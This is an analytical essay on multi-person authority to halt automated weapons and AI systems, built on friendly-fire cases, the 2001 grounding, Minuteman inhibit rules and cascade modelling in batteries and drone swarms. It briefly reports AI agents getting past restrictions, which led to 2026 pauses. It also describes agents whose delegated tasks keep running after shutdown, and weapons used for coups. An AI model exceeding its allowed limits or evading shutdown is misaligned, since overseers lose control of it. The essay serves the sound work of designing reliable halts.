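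The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It described the system's operation as largely automatic and said that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, so Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that scale, even very rare errors will occur. The crews had little experience of the software making mistakes, so they had little reason to expect that it was wrong about a given track.

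### Sicily, July 1943

The American drop on Sicily shows what can happen when commanders issue a hold-fire order hours in advance. On the night of 11 July 1943, two days into the Allied invasion, 144 transport aircraft carried American paratroopers to reinforce the beachhead at Gela. Their route took them over their own fleet and army, which had both been under air attack all day. The U.S. Army's official history, Albert Garland and Howard Smyth's *Sicily and the Surrender of Italy* (1965), gives the fullest account.

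That morning General George Patton, who commanded the American ground forces, told his subordinates to warn all their troops, especially the anti-aircraft gunners, that friendly transports would arrive late in the evening. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded the airborne division, checked with six gun crews and found that one had not heard about the drop. At about eight in the evening Patton tried to call off the operation because he thought the air raids were too heavy and the gunners too nervous, but he could not get through by radio.

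A large enemy raid began shortly before ten. Less than an hour later the first transports arrived and dropped their paratroopers without trouble. Then a single machine gun opened fire on the aircraft behind them, and within minutes guns across the beachhead and on the ships offshore had joined in. The gunners took their neighbours' fire as evidence that the aircraft were hostile, although most of those neighbours knew no more than they did. Twenty-three aircraft did not return, and 37 were badly damaged. The official history gives 81 dead, 132 wounded and 16 missing among the paratroopers, and 7 dead, 30 wounded and 53 missing among the aircrews, a total of 319 casualties. Other accounts give somewhat different totals, probably in part because they treat the missing differently.

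The ships were a weak point from the start because Patton's warning went to his own army, while the fleet took its orders from the Navy. Naval commanders had resisted promising a safe corridor and agreed only days before the invasion, on condition that the transports kept to a fixed route. Some gunners at sea apparently never received the warning, and others may have received it and fired anyway, as some gunners ashore must have done if Ridgway's check was at all representative.

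Suppose each battery in the twelve-battery ring had the five-in-six chance of hearing an order found in Ridgway's sample, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve had heard it would be about 11 per cent, and on average two would not have. Six crews are far too few to estimate a real rate, and batteries on one network would tend to miss an order together. But at Sicily a single gun was enough to start the rest firing, so a warning that reached most of the crews gave little protection.

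Once the firing had spread, a local halt could do almost nothing, because silencing one gun would have made little difference to aircraft under fire from hundreds. Only a cease-fire order across the beachhead and the fleet would have stopped the firing, and no commander could send an order that all the gunners would hear. Ridgway later concluded that so many people shared the responsibility that disciplinary action would do little good.

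### Kuwait, March 2026

In the most recent case, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three U.S. Air Force F-15E fighters during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait's defence ministry had reported the incident earlier on 2 March, the day of the statement, according to Jennings (2026), in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire', crews eject*. In September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service also list the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses.

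The phrase "air defences" may refer here to fighter aircraft rather than a missile battery on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspect that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. CENTCOM declined to comment on this while the investigation was open. If the sources are right, the person best placed to halt the attack was a pilot, perhaps with a controller on the radio.

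As with the Gettysburg's second missile, the loss of three aircraft raises the question of whether anyone could have stopped the shooting after the first mistake. The answer depends on the intervals between the shots, which do not seem to be public. An American officer who saw what was happening would presumably have had to ask the Kuwaitis to stop, which the Gettysburg's admiral did not have to do.

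### How far the cases carry over to automated weapons

No one in these cases failed to halt because a rule required a second signature. On the Gettysburg, one officer had enough authority to halt but did not act during the minute that mattered, and requiring a colleague's agreement would only have used up more of that minute. The cases are therefore evidence against adding signatures to narrow halts. They are much weaker evidence about wide halts, because only at Sicily was a wide cease fire clearly the remedy, and communications problems there would have blocked the order whether it needed one commander's approval or three.

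These cases also cast doubt on the idea that the person nearest the weapon knows best. In the Red Sea, the pilots and people on the carrier knew the aircraft was friendly, but the cruiser's crew did not. One response would be to let more people order a narrow halt, including neighbouring units and pilots under fire. Anyone in the fire unit may already give an order like stop fire. Extending that authority to people outside the unit would produce more mistaken halts, and an enemy with a radio could imitate a friendly pilot. It might still be worthwhile for a halt that covers a single target and lasts a minute or two, though none of these cases tests it.

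The public record is a poor guide to how often local halts fail, because investigators write long reports about aircraft that their own side shot down, while a crew that spots a friendly jet and holds its fire leaves little public trace. The Gettysburg's crew may have held its fire on the third Super Hornet for this reason, or may not have got round to firing. Two friendly aircraft destroyed by American Patriots is a very low rate against the Defense Science Board's figure of 41,000 sorties, but it is impossible to tell how much of that is due to operators who intervened and how much to software that was right.

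People also did most of the firing. The Gettysburg's captain decided to shoot, as did the gunners at Sicily, and only the missiles of 2 April 2003 launched without a person choosing the moment. An automated battery would not have tired after hours under attack or fired out of nerves because a neighbouring battery did, though a false track from that battery might have led it to fire. It would also have lacked whatever hesitation saved the third Super Hornet. If its software had classed that jet as a missile too, it would presumably have fired. A plea over a voice circuit would have stopped it only if someone was listening and had a switch within reach.

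## How many signatures a wider halt should need

The friendly-fire cases leave open how many people should agree before anyone stops a theater's defences or a whole force. The argument for requiring more of them as scope grows has four premises:

1. A mistaken or malicious halt does more damage the more it stops.
2. Local errors need fast local halts, so the person nearest the weapon should not have to wait for a colleague.
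3. A wide halt depends on information that no single post has.
4. Requiring several people to agree protects against one who is disloyal, deceived or panicking.

A tiered halt rule seems to follow from the four premises. All four are plausible, and the Gettysburg case supports the second. But the conclusion is weaker than the premises because they mostly concern the harm a halt can do, and a good rule must also account for the harm of failing to halt in time.

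### False halts and missed halts

In the twelve-battery ring, a wide halt weakens the defense more than its size suggests. If a commander halts battery 3 by mistake, batteries 2 and 4 still cover its segments, but if she halts all twelve, nothing covers the city.

The harm from missing a necessary halt also grows with scope. One faulty battery might shoot down an airliner, while twelve batteries with the same fault threaten every airliner near the city. A rule designed only to prevent false halts would make the most dangerous faults the hardest to stop. The right number of signatures therefore depends on how the harm from a missed halt compares with the harm from a false one.

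As an example with invented numbers, suppose a k-of-n rule lets any k of three officers order a halt. Each officer independently agrees in time with probability 0.9 when a halt is needed, and agrees with probability 0.05 when it is not. If two signatures are required, a needed halt succeeds when exactly two officers or all three agree, which has a probability of 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972.

| Signatures required | Needed halt succeeds | Unneeded halt passes |
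|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 0.01% |

Requiring a second signature prevents about 95 per cent of unneeded halts and blocks fewer than three in every hundred needed ones. Requiring a third prevents nearly all the remaining unneeded halts, but more than one in four needed halts then fail.

To choose between these rules, suppose that needed and unneeded requests are equally likely. The expected loss is then half the sum of two products: the chance of missing a needed halt times the loss from missing it, and the chance of passing an unneeded halt times the loss from passing it. In the next table, the less harmful error always has a loss of 1.

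| Signatures required | Both errors cost the same | False halt costs 100 times more | Missed halt costs 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.072 | 7.13 | **0.12** |
| 2 of 3 | **0.018** | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.136 | **0.14** | 13.55 |

With these probabilities, one signature gives the lowest loss if a missed halt is more than about five times as bad as a false one, and three do if a false halt is more than about 34 times as bad as a missed one. Two are best in between, including when the two errors are equally bad.

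The formula does not include scope, so if a false halt and a missed halt both become ten times as harmful, the best number of signatures stays the same. A designer who wants one signature for a battery and three for a theater is therefore claiming that the ratio of harm from a false halt to harm from a missed one is at least 170 times higher for the theater. That could be true in the middle of a war, when a theater-wide halt might let through an attack that decides the campaign. It is much less plausible in peacetime, when most of the aircraft on the screens are airliners. The same order could reasonably need one signature in peacetime and three a month later, if war has begun.

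The best number of signatures also depends on the share of requests that are warranted. If only one in fifty is, three signatures give the lowest loss even when both errors are equally harmful. Faults that reach an entire force are presumably rarer than faults in one battery, which would give the tiered rule some support that does not depend on how harmful each error is. But officers probably think harder before asking to stop an army than before asking to stop a launcher, so fewer of the wide requests may be frivolous. There is no data on which effect is larger.

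A rule can also name more signatories without requiring all of them to sign. If any three of five officers can order the halt, a needed halt succeeds 99.1 per cent of the time and an unneeded one passes 0.12 per cent of the time, both better than under a two-of-three rule. However, an enemy has two more people to bribe or impersonate, and the improvement depends on the officers making their mistakes independently.

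### Waiting and knowing

It is hard to dispute that narrow halts must be fast, but this does not imply that wide halts can wait, because a fault that strikes twelve batteries creates a local emergency at each one.

Each added signature lengthens the wait, and the last one lengthens it most. Suppose three officers answer a request independently and at random times, averaging ten minutes each. The first answer arrives after 3.3 minutes on average, the second after 8.3 and the third after 18.3. Even the first would come too late in a case like the Gettysburg's. A force could shorten the wait by keeping its signatories on duty together, but then they would probably look at the same screens and hear the same reports.

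A better historical test of the information premise comes from civil aviation. On 11 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped all civil flying over the United States. According to *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, the FAA's regional centers often made decisions independently, and each knew only part of what was going on.

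The halt began regionally after the second aircraft struck the World Trade Center at 9:03. Boston Center stopped departures in its area, and at 9:05 New York Center closed its airspace to all traffic. AIN (2007), an aviation trade publication, puts the New York order at 9:06 and says it was verbal, followed two minutes later by a written order that covered only the same center.

The FAA's Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, collected reports from the regions. By 9:25 its managers knew about the two crashes, a third missing airliner, and a hijacker's statement that he had "some planes". One of them asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop, which would keep aircraft from taking off. While executives there discussed it, the Command Center ordered the stop. At 9:42 the center learned from television that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, its national operations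 manager, then told every FAA facility to instruct all airborne aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident.

The Department of Transportation later said its secretary, Norman Mineta, had ordered all airborne traffic grounded at 9:25. AIN disputes this because the regional stops were well under way by then. The commission staff's account also places the decisive orders at the Command Center, and it is the more detailed of the two.

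The information premise holds up well here, since no regional center could have judged the national picture alone. But the Command Center needed everyone's reports, not their consent. This favours giving the power to halt to the post with the widest view. In a theater, that might be the headquarters of the area air defence commander, who already has that power.

On the same morning, FAA requests for military help had to pass through several levels of approval: FAA headquarters, the Pentagon's command center and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. When Cleveland Center asked at about 9:36 whether anyone had requested fighters to intercept the hijacked United 93, the FAA's Command Center replied that people well above it had to decide. At 9:49 the Command Center told headquarters that somebody had to decide in the next ten minutes, and was told that everybody had just left the room. United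 93 crashed at 10:03, and nobody at headquarters had asked the military for help with it.

The comparison is suggestive, but sending fighters is different from stopping traffic, and the officials also lacked information. Grounding the airliners was easy in one important respect, because they could land safely at the nearest airport and, like the grounded Ospreys, were not defending a city.

### A disloyal signatory

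The premise about bad actors covers only one of the two things a bad actor can do. If one of the three officers works for the enemy while the other two behave as before, she may want to halt a working defence or keep a faulty one running.

| Signatures required | Her false halt passes | A needed halt succeeds although she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 100% | 99% |
| 2 of 3 | 9.75% | 81% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.25% | 0% |

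If the decision must be unanimous, a single signatory has almost no power to cause a halt, but she can block any halt the force needs. If two of three signatures are enough, she cannot reliably cause or block one.

Which danger is worse depends on who the bad actor is. A foreign agent in an air defence headquarters would want a halt, while a commander using automated weapons to seize power would want to prevent one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, focuses on the second danger. It argues that a coup today needs soldiers who will go along with it, and that AI could remove that need by giving one person a force that obeys only that person. The report proposes, among other remedies, a remote off-switch that humans control, for an emergency in which the weapons themselves attempt a coup. The switch would be hard-coded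 so that it does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended.

They do not specify who would hold the switch. If it required the signature of the officer leading a coup, it would be useless against that coup. But a switch that one person could use alone could also help a coup. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have historically been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and switching off everyone else's weapons would be an effective way to do that. Requiring two signatures from a pool of three people who answer to different institutions would be a reasonable compromise, though it would give only partial protection against each kind of plot.

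### When every signatory sees the same false picture

All the figures so far assume that the officers make their mistakes independently, but officers who rely on the same display would seldom do so. If the ring's fusion node showed all twelve batteries firing at airliners, three generals would see the same picture, and the agreement of the second and third would add very little evidence.

On 11 September 2001, several people at several posts accepted the same false report, and none of them had a separate source for it. At 9:21 Boston Center told the air defence sector covering the north-eastern United States that American Airlines Flight 11 was still flying and heading for Washington, although it had hit the World Trade Center about 35 minutes earlier. Boston had got the report from FAA headquarters. A technician at the sector told the mission crew commander, who told the battle commander,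 and fighters took off from Langley in Virginia to get between Washington and the reported aircraft. The 9/11 Commission's staff could not find out where the mistake had started.

The effect on a multi-signature rule can be large. Suppose that one unneeded request in twenty comes with a false picture so convincing that each officer agrees with probability 0.9, as in a real emergency, and that each officer agrees to only about 0.5 per cent of the other unneeded requests. Each officer still agrees to 5 per cent of unneeded requests overall, as before.

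| Signatures required | Unneeded halt passes, separate mistakes | Unneeded halt passes, sometimes a shared false picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 6.5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 4.9% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 3.6% |

The second signature now removes only a quarter of the unneeded halts, compared with about 95 per cent before. If both errors are equally harmful, one signature becomes the best rule, with an expected loss of 0.033 against 0.038 for two. The third signature still stops a few more unneeded halts, but only because a signer may be slow to answer or out of reach, which blocks genuine halts just as often.

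Shared errors can also block a halt that the force needs. If every screen wrongly shows a healthy network, all three officers will refuse the halt. If an enemy jams the network that carries their answers, none of them can approve it.

A designer could choose signatories who see different evidence, perhaps one at the radars, one in civil air traffic control and one in contact with the pilots. The Gettysburg case supports this, because the people who knew that the jet was friendly were mostly outside the cruiser. But people with different evidence will also agree less readily about real emergencies. If each officer's chance of agreeing to a needed halt fell from 0.9 to 0.8, a rule of two out of three would succeed 89.6 per cent of the time, down from 97.2. That reduction may be acceptable when the main danger is deception.

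### A fault in every unit

Critics of tiers can argue that the widest halt should be the easiest to order, because only a wide halt can deal with a fault that every unit shares. A bad software update reaches all units at once, so halting one of twelve batteries leaves the other eleven firing. The harm done in each minute spent finding another general to sign grows with the number of units still firing.

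The Patriot system had such a fault in 1991. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traces it to how the system's computer handled time. The clock kept time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a target would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into a number with decimals, and its 24-bit registers lost a little precision each time. The error was about one millionth of the time since the system had started, so it grew the longer the system ran.

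The radar used the prediction to set its range gate, the region it searched for the target on its next pass. An error in the time moved the gate away from the target.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the clock (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, a Patriot battery would lose an incoming Scud, an Iraqi ballistic missile, because the missile would be outside the area its radar was searching. On 25 February 1991, a battery defending the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours. It did not engage the Scud that hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 Americans.

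A restart set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. The Army had received Israeli data on 11 February showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, so by simple proportion the limit was about 20 hours. GAO found that officials had not used the data to work this out. They released corrected software on 16 February and warned users on 21 February that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without saying how long was too long. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud strike there.

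The Patriot failure at Dhahran partly supports the critics, because the fault ran through the fleet and a prompt, fleet-wide remedy would probably have given the battery a chance to engage the Scud. But GAO's account contains no sign that anyone asked for a halt and failed to get enough signatures. The crew could presumably have restarted its own system, but it had not been told to do so every eight hours or so.

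The order would have allowed the batteries to restart one at a time. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and seaports, and restarting them in turn would have taken nine minutes at most. If each restarted every eight hours, it would have been off for about 0.3 per cent of the time. A wide halt can thus be a series of short local halts, which makes it much less dangerous than its scope suggests.

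Once a battery had run for more than 20 hours, the fault left it unable to track Scuds, so restarting it gave up almost no protection against them. When a shared fault has already disabled a weapon, one signature should be enough to halt it. When someone only suspects a fault and the weapons still work, a mistaken halt would give up all the protection they provide.

Commanders can be wary of even small interruptions in wartime. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders declined to attach external ones because they thought the recorders might cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders attached them, and the data revealed the fault. Yet the Army modified the software six times during the conflict, and each planned installation took a battery out of service for at least an hour or two, far longer than the restart that would have helped at Dhahran. A panel of three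 American generals might well have refused an urgent request to stop every Patriot over a timing error but approved the same restarts as part of a maintenance schedule.

The AI company OpenAI paused training and some uses of its most capable models more than once in 2026, after its agents got past restrictions on what they could do. Stopping one copy of a model would not have removed a fault shared by all of them, which is similar to the critics' argument for wide halts. But a company that pauses its models loses time and money while its rivals carry on, and it does not have to defend against incoming missiles. The grounding of 2001 is a weak precedent for the same reason.

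Making the widest halt the easiest would also help an enemy, who could stop the whole force by deceiving or impersonating one person. The case for an easy wide halt is strongest when the halt is brief, for example if it lapses unless colleagues confirm it.

### Two crews to launch, one to delay

The Minuteman force, America's land-based nuclear missiles, already requires different numbers of people to start a launch and to stop one. Two-person crews control the missiles from underground launch centers, and both members must turn keys and switches together to send one launch vote. Wiese's undated Air Force article, *The myth of the big red button*, quotes the officer in charge of the codes as saying that a launch takes votes from two separate crews. *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* (US Air Force, 2016) also refers to two different votes.

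One crew is enough to interrupt an unauthorized launch. The US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) normally require at least two launch centers in each squadron to be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. A crew that sees a launch command without having received an authenticated order must begin the inhibit procedure immediately, without needing permission. A single launch vote starts a timer of at least 30 minutes, or six hours on one version of the system, to give other crews time to notice the vote and stop it.

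Other rules in the same document favour stopping even more clearly. If only one launch center can still control a missile, that center's launch panel must normally hold only the inhibit code, so the crew can prevent a launch but not order one. If a missile cannot respond to an inhibit command, personnel must usually lock it in a safe condition by hand. A similar rule for automated weapons would forbid leaving a weapon active once it could no longer receive a halt order. These rules date from 1996, and later editions may differ.

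According to Wiese, several launch centers can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch. A lone officer can therefore delay a launch but cannot stop it if enough colleagues want to carry out the President's order.

The Minuteman rules are good evidence that a force can make very dangerous weapons easy to halt and still function. They carry over best to automated weapons that attack, such as a group of drones on its way to a target, because waiting usually does an attacker little harm. They carry over poorly to air defence. A nuclear missile in its silo is already in its safe state, and delaying an unauthorized launch by half an hour harms nobody, but an air defence battery that held its fire for half an hour could let an entire raid through. The inhibit power also works against launches that nobody has ordered, whereas a person who halts an air defence usually interrupts a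 mission that her superiors want to continue. One signature might therefore be right for halting every attack drone in a theater, and two for halting its air defences.

### Proposals to divide command

Published proposals for multi-person control of autonomous weapons mostly concern orders to use them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no one person control too many fully autonomous weapons, and offer two ways to arrange this. A force could keep its present chain of command, with junior officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so that a general could command a large group only through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together but follow only orders that several people had approved, and larger changes in strategic objectives could require more people to approve them. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that a court might be able to veto unlawful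 orders.

The second arrangement comes close to a tiered rule, but its tiers apply to what a force sets out to do. The report discusses off-switches separately and does not specify how many approvals they need. It also expresses great uncertainty about which specific rules would work best. Applying the approval rule to every order, including an order to stop, would produce the tiered halt rule with all the problems above. Applying it only to the use of force would make attacking harder while keeping stopping easy, as with Minuteman.

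A later article, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026), includes a limit on the autonomous force that any one human can command, along with multi-party authorization and geofencing, which confines a weapon to a set area. These measures are meant to make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opposition. The article cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis as an example of a check that automation could remove. It also warns that the Pentagon could rescind its directive on autonomous weapons at any time, and suggests using the annual defence bill to put rules into law. It doesn't specify the size of the limit or the number of approvals, and it accepts that safeguards which slow adoption have real drawbacks.

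Limiting how many batteries one officer can command would affect halts even without a rule about them. Suppose three officers each commanded four of the ring's twelve batteries, and nobody above them could give the batteries orders directly. Stopping all twelve would take all three officers. If each independently acted in time with probability 0.9, the whole ring would stop 72.9 per cent of the time, the same as under a rule requiring three signatures. But at least eight batteries would stop 97.2 per cent of the time, whereas under the signature rule one missing officer would leave all twelve firing. Divided command would be better than joint consent if the danger is weapons firing at the wrong targets, but it might be worse during a real attack, because one mistaken officer could shut down a third of the defence.

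Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in June 2026, argues that human involvement should depend on the stakes of each action and not on "a single global switch" for the whole system. A drone might collect sensor data or change position by itself, but a person would have to approve a strike near protected civilian buildings. The system would pause for a fixed period and abort if no approval arrived. A mechanism outside the AI model would enforce this, because an adversary who can influence a model's inputs can often make it treat a forbidden act as allowed.

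The article is about permission to act, so applying it to halts extends its argument. Its point about deception applies directly to signatories who rely on the same automated display as the weapons, since whoever fooled the weapons might also fool the signatories. Its preference for inaction suits attack drones much better than air defence, where an abort can be what the enemy wants.

For halts too, stakes are a better guide than scope alone to how many signatures an order should need, since a theater-wide weapons hold in a quiet week can do less harm than standing down one battery during a raid. But the number of batteries in an order is easy to check, while its stakes have to be judged, often in a hurry. An officer who wanted a halt quickly would have a reason to call the stakes low, so somebody else would have to check her assessment, which amounts to a second signature.

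## How one halt spreads through automated dependencies

Automated weapons rely on one another for tracks, permission to fire and spare capacity, so an order to halt one system can unintentionally stop others that it doesn't list. The effective scope of a halt is everything that stops working because of it, whether or not the order names it.

The definition needs a threshold because a battery with poorer tracks than usual is degraded but not stopped. In the twelve-battery ring, a battery counts as stopped when it can no longer engage targets automatically. If every battery that lost some performance also counted, almost any halt in a network would be wide.

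### Five ways to depend on another system

Military manuals describe some of these links separately. The grouping below is an inference from how networked weapons work.

| Dependency | Example | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Batteries 1 to 4 lose the radar that feeds them | Within seconds, as tracks go out of date |
| Orders | A battery that must ask before each shot loses its headquarters | At the next target |
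| Capacity | Battery 3 stops, and batteries 2 and 4 take over its targets | In the next large wave |
| Protection | The guns that shoot down drones around a radar stop firing | When an enemy attacks the radar |
| Reaction to silence | A drone flies home after losing contact with its relay | When its timer runs out |

Some of these effects are easier to notice than others. If an officer halts a radar by mistake, operators see their tracks go stale almost at once. If she halts the guns that protect the radar, the halt has no visible effect until drones arrive, perhaps days later, and few people may then connect the two events.

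A battery under centralized control depends on orders from its headquarters and stops if it loses them, but one under decentralized control keeps operating. A commander who switches her batteries from one mode to the other therefore changes whether halting the headquarters' computers would also stop the batteries, probably without thinking about it.

### Needing every input or any input

A system that needs all its inputs stops as soon as one fails, while a system that can work from any single input stops only when it has lost them all. Each battery in the ring can take tracks from either its own radar or the fusion node, so it keeps working until it loses both.

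A sensible safety measure could undo this. Suppose that after an incident like the Gettysburg's, the ring's designers required the node to confirm that a target was not friendly before any battery fired. Halting that one computer would then stop all twelve batteries.

To trace what a halt will stop, a planner needs a list of the systems and a statement of what each one requires. Battery 1, for instance, requires its own launchers and either the first radar or the node with at least one other radar. The planner then works through the list:

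1. Mark as stopped every system that the order names.
2. Check each remaining system against its statement, and mark it if it no longer has what it needs.
3. Go through the list again, because a system marked late may have been feeding one that passed the check earlier.
4. Finish when a full pass marks nothing new.

The marked systems make up the effective scope. The ring has sixteen systems (twelve batteries, three radars and the node), so the tracing takes sixteen passes at most, and a computer could do it instantly. For the radars it gives these results:

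| Radars halted | Batteries that stop, node working | Batteries that stop, node down |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 4 |
| Two | 0 | 8 |
| All three | 12 | 12 |

The zeros assume that a radar on the far side of the ring has good enough coverage to serve every battery, which is optimistic. Halting the node alone also stops no batteries, since each still has its own radar. But it removes the backup, so losing a radar would then stop four batteries.

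If losing an input can only stop a system, a planner can check the systems in any order and reach the same answer about which ones will stop. This is no longer guaranteed if one system's silence can start another, because the second may supply an input that keeps a third running. The planner then needs to know the timing as well as the dependencies.

### When the load moves to the neighbours

Whether a battery can cope with extra work depends on the size of the attack. In the ring's standard wave of 96 targets, each battery takes eight, four from the segment on each side. If an officer halts battery 3, battery 2 has to take all eight targets in the segment the two shared, plus its usual four from the other side. That makes 12 targets against a capacity of 10, and battery 4 faces the same load.

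What happens next depends on how the batteries are designed to handle overload. If an overloaded battery fires at ten targets and ignores the rest, some targets may get through, but battery 3 is still the only one that has stopped. If an overloaded battery instead shuts itself down, perhaps because its designers wanted to protect a saturated radar, batteries 2 and 4 shut down. Batteries 1 and 5 then face 12 targets each and shut down too, followed by batteries 12 and 6, then 11 and 7, then 10 and 8. Battery 9, left with 16 targets, shuts down last. If each of these six rounds took twenty seconds, the whole ring would be shut down two minutes after an officer halted one battery.

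This cascade happens only in a large raid. When a battery stops, each neighbour's load rises by half. The neighbour stays within its limit of ten targets if each battery normally faces no more than 6.67, or 80 across the whole wave. On a quiet night, the same order would halt only one battery.

Designers could reduce the risk by pooling interceptors, so that any battery may fire at any target around the ring. The batteries still running would then share the whole wave equally.

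| Batteries halted | Highest load if only neighbours help | Load on each battery if pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 12 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 12 or 16 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 12 or 16 | 10.7 |

Without pooling, a running battery's load reaches 16 when both its neighbours are halted. With pooling, the ring absorbs two halts, but the third overloads all nine remaining batteries at once. If overloaded batteries shut down, all nine would do so together, leaving nobody time to step in.

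Pooling also assumes that interceptors can reach across the whole ring, which is doubtful, and that each battery has an up-to-date list of the targets the others have taken. That list would probably come from the fusion node, so pooling would make every battery depend on what is now a backup. Removing the shutdown rule would be simpler and would keep the effective scope of a single halt at one battery, whatever the size of the raid.

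### Halts that leave work running

A halt can also stop too little. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes this problem in tests of AI agents, which are programs that plan and act towards a goal. An agent may have handed work to another agent, scheduled a task for later or launched a program that runs independently, and all of this continues after the agent is stopped. Stopping the agent can even cause new activity, for example if another program is set to start a task when the agent's regular signal stops. The article proposes designs but reports no trials of them.

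Lu's remedy is coordinated shutdown. The test environment records the work each agent starts or delegates, and the agents cannot alter these records. To stop an agent, a controller uses the records to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and withdraw access. Before it stops the agent, it has to disable any task set to start when the agent goes silent. If a service must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over first. An independent verifier then looks for anything still running, though in an emergency the stop should not wait for this check.

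The same problem could arise in the ring. Suppose battery 3 mistakes an airliner for a missile and, because it is short of interceptors, passes the engagement to battery 4. Halting battery 3 would not stop battery 4 from firing. Even if battery 3 had not yet passed on the engagement, halting it would do so if the ring's software gave a silent battery's targets to its neighbours. A hold fire order for the airliner's track would work better, as long as every battery received it, because it would apply to whichever battery had the target.

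Lu's advice about replacements suits air defence well, since a commander could make sure battery 4 had taken over the real targets before she stopped battery 3. But the advice is hard to follow when battery 3 is about to fire at an airliner. Lu also accepts that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks. A commander who could not tell which battery had inherited the false target might have to hold all twelve batteries. A shutdown also cannot necessarily undo an effect that has already left the operators' control, such as an interceptor in flight that nobody can divert.

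### Drones that hand over their tasks

A swarm can limit how far one drone's halt spreads if the other drones respond when it enters a safe state. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) propose such a design for civil search and rescue. Each drone carries a safety monitor on separate hardware, which checks its propulsion, navigation and communications. If a motor fails, the monitor limits the drone's speed. If satellite positioning becomes unreliable, the drone lands, and if it loses contact with the swarm, it returns to base. The monitor also reports the drone's condition to the swarm, and the swarm's planning software reassigns an impaired drone's search area to healthy neighbours.

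A drone with one failed part can stay in the swarm. The planning software assigns a degraded drone an infinite cost for tasks that need agility, so the drone never receives them, but only a moderate cost for relaying radio signals. In a worked example with a damaged motor, the monitor detects the fault within 50 milliseconds and restricts the drone within 100, and the swarm reassigns the drone's work within half a second.

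These are design figures, because the researchers have not yet built or flown the system. They calculate that if the flight computer fails about once in 10,000 hours, the monitor would need to catch more than 99.91 per cent of flight-critical faults to keep uncontrolled crashes below one per ten million flight hours.

The design's rules for lost contact have less welcome effects. Drones that lose the swarm's radio network go home even if their own radios work. The swarm may use a ground relay to extend that network, so an officer who switched off the relay could send home every drone that depended on it. If the swarm loses the ground control station, however, it replans among its own members and carries on, so an operator could not stop it by switching off the station.

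That behaviour suits a search for a missing hiker, but an armed swarm would need a different rule. Under the HALO Act's limits on weapons that lose contact, switching off the control station could halt most of a swarm's attacks, whether or not the operator intended it.

Handing over tasks can also spread an error. When a drone's motor fails, a neighbour can take its tasks because they are still valid. But if someone halts a drone because it misidentifies targets, its neighbours may inherit the false targets and, if they run the same software, make the same mistake.

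Mixed swarms can depend heavily on a few aircraft. In *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms*, Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a fixed-wing aircraft at high altitude that maintains the communication link for small quadcopters near the ground. They represent a swarm as a graph, with vehicles as points and communication or sensing links as lines that change over time. If one relay is the only connection between two parts of this graph, removing it splits the swarm, and an order sent to one part may not reach the other.

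Joshi and colleagues argue that mixed swarms are more resilient overall, partly because a failure that affects one vehicle in a uniform swarm is likely to affect the rest in the same way. They measure resilience by averaging how much of its normal performance a swarm keeps under each possible failure, and an average can hide a critical relay. If nine scouts depend on one relay, and performance is proportional to the number of scouts in contact, losing a scout leaves eight-ninths of normal performance and losing the relay leaves none. The average over the ten possible losses is 0.8, even though halting the relay would stop the mission.

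### The stock market on 24 August 2015

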